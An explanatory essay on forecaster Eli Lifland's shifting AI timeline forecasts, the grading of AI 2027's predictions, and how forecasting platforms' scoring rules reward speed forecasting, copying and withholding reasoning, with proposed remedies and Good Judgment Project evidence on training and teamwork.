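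He was more cautious in revising his forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He had roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance at a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Lifland now put it at about 20% by 2036, with a median around 2050. He changed his forecast partly because of MATH, but also because he had reconsidered his doubts about early dates and been influenced by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*.

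Lifland said he didn't know how much a benchmark result should change a forecast like this. He adjusted his forecast according to how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked, and called the method "very brittle".

One commenter on the retrospective argued for a bigger change. All the forecasts seemed to have been wrong in the same direction, so the commenter thought human-level AI should also be expected sooner. The commenter also wanted to rely more on how long other hard technical problems had taken to solve. A count of these, which the commenter admitted was very sketchy, suggested a median of about 35 years, and the commenter saw rapid progress in machine learning as a reason to go lower.

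Lifland replied that he didn't want to update too strongly on a few data points. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had instead found weak evidence that the community overestimated progress. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average AI question, but not enough to outweigh that finding. He also pointed out that his median was already only 28 years away.

Lifland's caution was reasonable on the evidence he had. The two misses were closely related, because both came from underestimating language models, and progress on altered images in the same contest had been slower than expected. But the broader record he relied on was also thin. Metaculus later analysed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones about AI, and found that the community clearly beat simple baselines. Too few questions had resolved since earlier findings on optimism and pessimism for it to say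 whether they still held. It also warned that a good record across all AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. A question about how many AI papers researchers will publish, for example, may have little bearing on when machines will match human abilities.

As for the direction, the commenter has so far been right. Lifland's medians have moved much earlier than 2050, though not steadily:

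| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |

AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. An Automated Coder is easier to achieve than AGI, so the drop from 2035 to 2032 in the table reflects the change of milestone, not a revised view.

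### Whether the bias persisted

By 2025 forecasters as a group had largely stopped underestimating benchmarks. In a survey that year, 421 people, many of them fairly junior AI professionals, predicted where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
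| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

The benchmark errors were all much smaller than the 38-point miss on MATH, although the forecasters badly underestimated revenue. The survey gives no score for Lifland himself. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he resolved the questions. Three of his colleagues at the project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, placed 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. On the questions where they did worst relative to other forecasters, they had predicted too much progress.

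*AI 2027* also proved too fast at first. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, though. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. It also recorded clear misses in the section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and the leading American company tightens its security.

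These grades measure Lifland's own forecasts only indirectly, because the scenario was faster than he expected. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. In April 2025 his median for that milestone was 2030. The team's model gave December 2028, but he had added time to allow for possible mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, and that 2030 looked closer to the truth.

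The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the team expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August he put 10% on an Automated Coder by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070, so his distribution this time was very wide.

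The largest surprise came that November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up at under 4%. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

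As in 2022, progress was so fast that it fell in the far tail of a forecast Lifland had helped to make. This also undercut his satisfaction in August with having added time to the model. But the new dates are still forecasts, and they depend heavily on one estimate for one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Other evidence suggests that *AI 2027* remains too fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the tasks that AI can complete in the scenario are more than 110 times as long as those it completes at the two companies. Naam's figures measure the length of tasks, while METR's measure the speed of progress, so both could be right. Lifland's tendency to underestimate progress therefore shrank on benchmarks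 and reversed in the scenario he co-wrote, but it seems to have returned in his forecasts of how soon AI would speed up its own development.

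## Effort, incentives and practice

Lifland came to think he had spent much of his forecasting time badly. To climb the Metaculus leaderboard, he spent several months predicting and updating on every question due to resolve within a year and a half. That took him to 9th place, but he later thought he should have studied fewer questions in more depth and picked ones that mattered.

By this he meant questions whose forecasts could change an important decision, such as how a foundation divides its grants. He knew of few clear successes. Metaculus forecasts had reportedly been useful to the local government in El Paso during the pandemic, and a tournament on the site had supported Virginia's health department. He doubted that reluctant decision-makers were the main obstacle, because he had seen organizations eager for crowd forecasts receive ones he wouldn't have trusted himself. He blamed much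 of the problem on what the platforms reward.

### How scoring rewards volume

Under the points system Metaculus used at the time, forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so almost any extra question was worth answering. Sempere (Lifland's Samotsvety teammate) and Lawsen examine the effects of this incentive in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). One of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question "with no thought". They also found that at least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the community.

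Adding up relative Brier scores, as INFER did, can also reward copying. If the site compares newcomers with the participants' average score, a newcomer who enters the mean forecast beats that average by twice the variance of the participants' forecasts, whatever the outcome. Copying therefore never hurts, and it helps whenever participants disagree. If the site instead compares newcomers with the score of the mean forecast, copying gains nothing.

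Forecasters who do think for themselves still score better by spreading their time across many questions. Suppose a forecaster beats the crowd by 0.02 on average after ten minutes on a question, and by 0.15 after five hours. Spending ten minutes on each of thirty questions also takes five hours but gains 0.60 in total, four times as much. This approach does better on the leaderboard even if the researched question is the only one anybody will act on. Lifland complained that most platforms weight all questions about equally, although some matter far more than others.

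Speed forecasting also makes the crowd slower to react to news. Someone who copies the median on hundreds of questions rarely goes back to update, and their old forecasts still count toward the average.

Ranking people by their average score has the opposite problem: it penalizes them for answering hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with a good average should avoid uncertain events, even when they know the exact probability. Lifland's average on GJOpen was 0.23, so by their reasoning he could expect to worsen it by answering any question where the true probability lay between about 13% and 87%. GJOpen removes some of this incentive by comparing forecasters with others on the same questions.

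A further flaw affected GJOpen and Foretell. The Brier score rewards honesty on a single forecast, but these sites averaged it over the days a question was open, and some questions close early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected penalty for reporting $p$ during those two weeks, and zero afterwards, is

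$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

This is smallest when $p$ is about 74%, so a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJOpen question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability started too high. They didn't think anyone had done this deliberately, since people can pick up the habit just by treating their scores as feedback. Lifland suspected that he slightly overrated the chance of events on GJOpen, which is the direction this rule rewards. But this could easily be a coincidence, because his chart covers so few independent questions.

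### Why forecasters kept quiet

Lifland noticed that when he explained his reasoning on Metaculus, the community moved towards his forecast, so he stopped explaining it. He wrote that he liked to think of himself as altruistic, but he was also competitive.

Forecasters who share their reasoning can lose most of their scoring advantage over the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, while a better-informed forecaster correctly gives it 80%. On GJOpen's scale, the forecaster's expected lead over the crowd is 0.08. If the forecaster posts a persuasive comment and the crowd moves to 75%, the crowd's expected penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.325, but the forecaster's expected lead falls to 0.005. The lead shrinks to a sixteenth of its size because it depends on the square of the gap between the two forecasts, and that gap has shrunk to a quarter.

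Lifland's observation alone doesn't show that his comments changed the crowd's forecasts. Good forecasters are often early, and others may have reached the same view when they read the same news. To test whether his comments had an effect, he would have had to post his reasoning on a random selection of questions and withhold it on the rest.

Other forecasters also commented rarely. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, and the tenth on 60%. They suspect the rates would be higher without the incentive to stay silent, but speed forecasting could produce the same pattern, since someone answering hundreds of questions has little time to write. They also quote an unnamed top-ten forecaster who had cut back on comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing "it's better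 for me not to share". That forecaster could be Lifland, so the quote may not be independent support.

They also worry that if generous forecasters help their rivals and get nothing back, less generous ones will gradually overtake them. But forecasters can also benefit from sharing their reasoning, since other users often point out flaws in weak arguments. Even forecasters who kept their reasoning private revealed something, because users on GJOpen and Foretell could see one another's probabilities, and an unexplained 100% from someone with a strong record was already a hint.

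Forecasts are also less useful to the people they are meant to help when forecasters don't explain their reasoning. Michael Story, who directs the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, argued in 2022 that officials facing an outbreak need to know why forecasters expect a certain number of cases, as well as the number. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that readers can learn little even from forecasters with excellent records who work on very important questions. It gives most credit to a Forecasting Research Institute project that listed the points on which two camps disagreed and measured how much of the dispute each one explained, but even that didn't help the essayist revise their view of the world. Some of these forecasters were working for clients, so leaderboards can't fully explain why forecasters share so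 little of their reasoning.

### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

Lifland's main example of a well-funded effort that produced little was Metaculus's tournament on AI progress, which offered \$50,000 in prizes. Each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. Few commented in the first round, so the organizers began requiring three comments from each participant, but most of these were brief and uninformative. He also thought that, on at least one question, the community hadn't fully adjusted its forecast after an AI system set a new record.

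He also thought the questions mostly tested whether people could extend a trend and put a sensible probability distribution around it. Statistical models can already do that when there is plenty of past data. Human judgment adds more when data are scarce or a trend may be about to break.

Lifland placed only 15th in the tournament, so he wasn't a neutral critic. His error over seasonal changes in paper counts also shows that extending a trend takes some care. But the number of forecasters and the comments are the stronger part of his case, because anyone could check them.

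Lifland also saw thin discussion where cash prizes weren't the cause, on a set of animal welfare questions from Rethink Priorities, a research organization. Each question attracted 25 to 45 forecasters, but the researcher who had written the questions also wrote most of the comments. Lifland suspected that most participants were skimming the question and slightly adjusting the existing forecast. He thought it unrealistic to expect more from volunteers when a sensible first answer would take nearly as much work as a research report.

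He proposed building questions around disagreements instead. An organizer might bring together one person who expects transformative AI by 2030 and another who expects it after 2100, and look for events in the next year or two that they would bet on differently. The results would show whose picture of the world was more accurate, and forecasters would get feedback quickly.

### Proposed remedies

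The most direct way to discourage speed forecasting is to give important questions more weight on leaderboards or in prizes. Lifland acknowledged that people will disagree about which questions are important, and suggested publishing the reasons for each weighting or keeping separate leaderboards for separate causes.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring everyone on every question, using the community median wherever a person hasn't forecast. Copying the median would then earn nothing extra, and nobody could improve their average by skipping hard questions. The drawback is that people would get no reward for being among the first to forecast a question.

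Rewarding people for sharing is harder. If a site paid for comments that received upvotes, forecasters would have a reason not to upvote their rivals. One reader of Lifland's post thought visible recognition might be enough, and already got more satisfaction from upvotes than from ranking. A prize with judges avoids the voting problem but may reward a persuasive argument for a bad forecast. The contest that Lifland and Yagudin announced in February 2022 ran this risk because write-ups were due before many of the questions had probably resolved. The deadline was 11 March, according to the notice preserved by Scene Wiki. Sempere and Lawsen planned to test a scheme that avoids this risk by using a comment's usefulness to multiply its author's score on the question, so that good advice attached to a poor forecast earns nothing.

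They also give a formula that would reward cooperation directly:

$$S = \alpha B_{\text{forecaster}} + \beta B_{\text{crowd}} - \gamma B_{\text{prior}}$$

Each $B$ is a Brier score, the prior is a starting forecast from the organizers, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. A lower $S$ is better, so forecasters benefit when either their own forecasts or the crowd's improve. But this works only if the organizers pay each person according to $S$, because using it to divide a fixed prize would again make one person's gain another's loss. Organizers would therefore not know in advance what a tournament will cost, which few funders would like.

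Lifland also suggested hiding comments for perhaps two weeks so that commenters could keep their lead. The delay would slow collaboration and make it harder for forecasters to show their expertise. Team competition, which Foretell already offered, has fewer obvious drawbacks. It encourages teammates to help one another, although they still have a reason to withhold information from other teams.

### Training, updating and teamwork

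The best evidence on what improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, with hundreds of questions on world affairs. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of written training on base rates, common biases and averaging several estimates. The trained group was more accurate in all four years.

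The project assigned the training at random, so the improvement must be due to the module and not to keener people signing up for it. It is less clear why the module worked. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained forecasters. The project averaged scores over time, so people who updated more often had the advantage of taking in later news. The project's researchers thought the training also improved accuracy directly.

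The trained group made more forecasts per question but no more in total, which implies that they covered fewer questions. That is close to what Lifland wished he had done. This doesn't test his advice, though, because the group had also learned about base rates and biases.

The project's findings on effort are weaker. Forecasters who deliberated longer and updated more tended to do better, but deliberation time was one of several modest predictors. A model combining these with measures such as intelligence and political knowledge had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, though it is unclear how the project measured that commitment. Talented or enthusiastic people may choose to spend more time, so these findings don't show how much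 Lifland would have gained by deliberating longer.

Teamwork had a large effect. On average, the project's teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, apparently meaning that their Brier scores were 23% lower. Teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15–30%, but the project had already picked their members for accuracy. Lifland's Brier score on GJOpen was about 24% below the median, and he sometimes acted on other forecasters' tips. Comparing his lead with the teams' is rough because the questions and scoring periods differ, but working with good colleagues could explain a substantial part of a lead that size.

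Lifland knew of research showing some improvement from about an hour of training, but of none testing whether people keep improving with extensive practice. He guessed that the returns diminish sharply. He also guessed, very roughly, that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety would become superforecasters if they put in the time. He therefore thought the title partly reflects a willingness to make the hundred or so forecasts on GJOpen needed to qualify.

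About 70% of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which shows that their success wasn't mostly luck. But that persistence can't show whether practice helped, since they could have stayed at the top through talent or continued effort. Lifland's record can't show this either, because he changed platforms and subjects as he gained experience. A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to months of practice with feedback and others to none, then score both groups on the same new questions.
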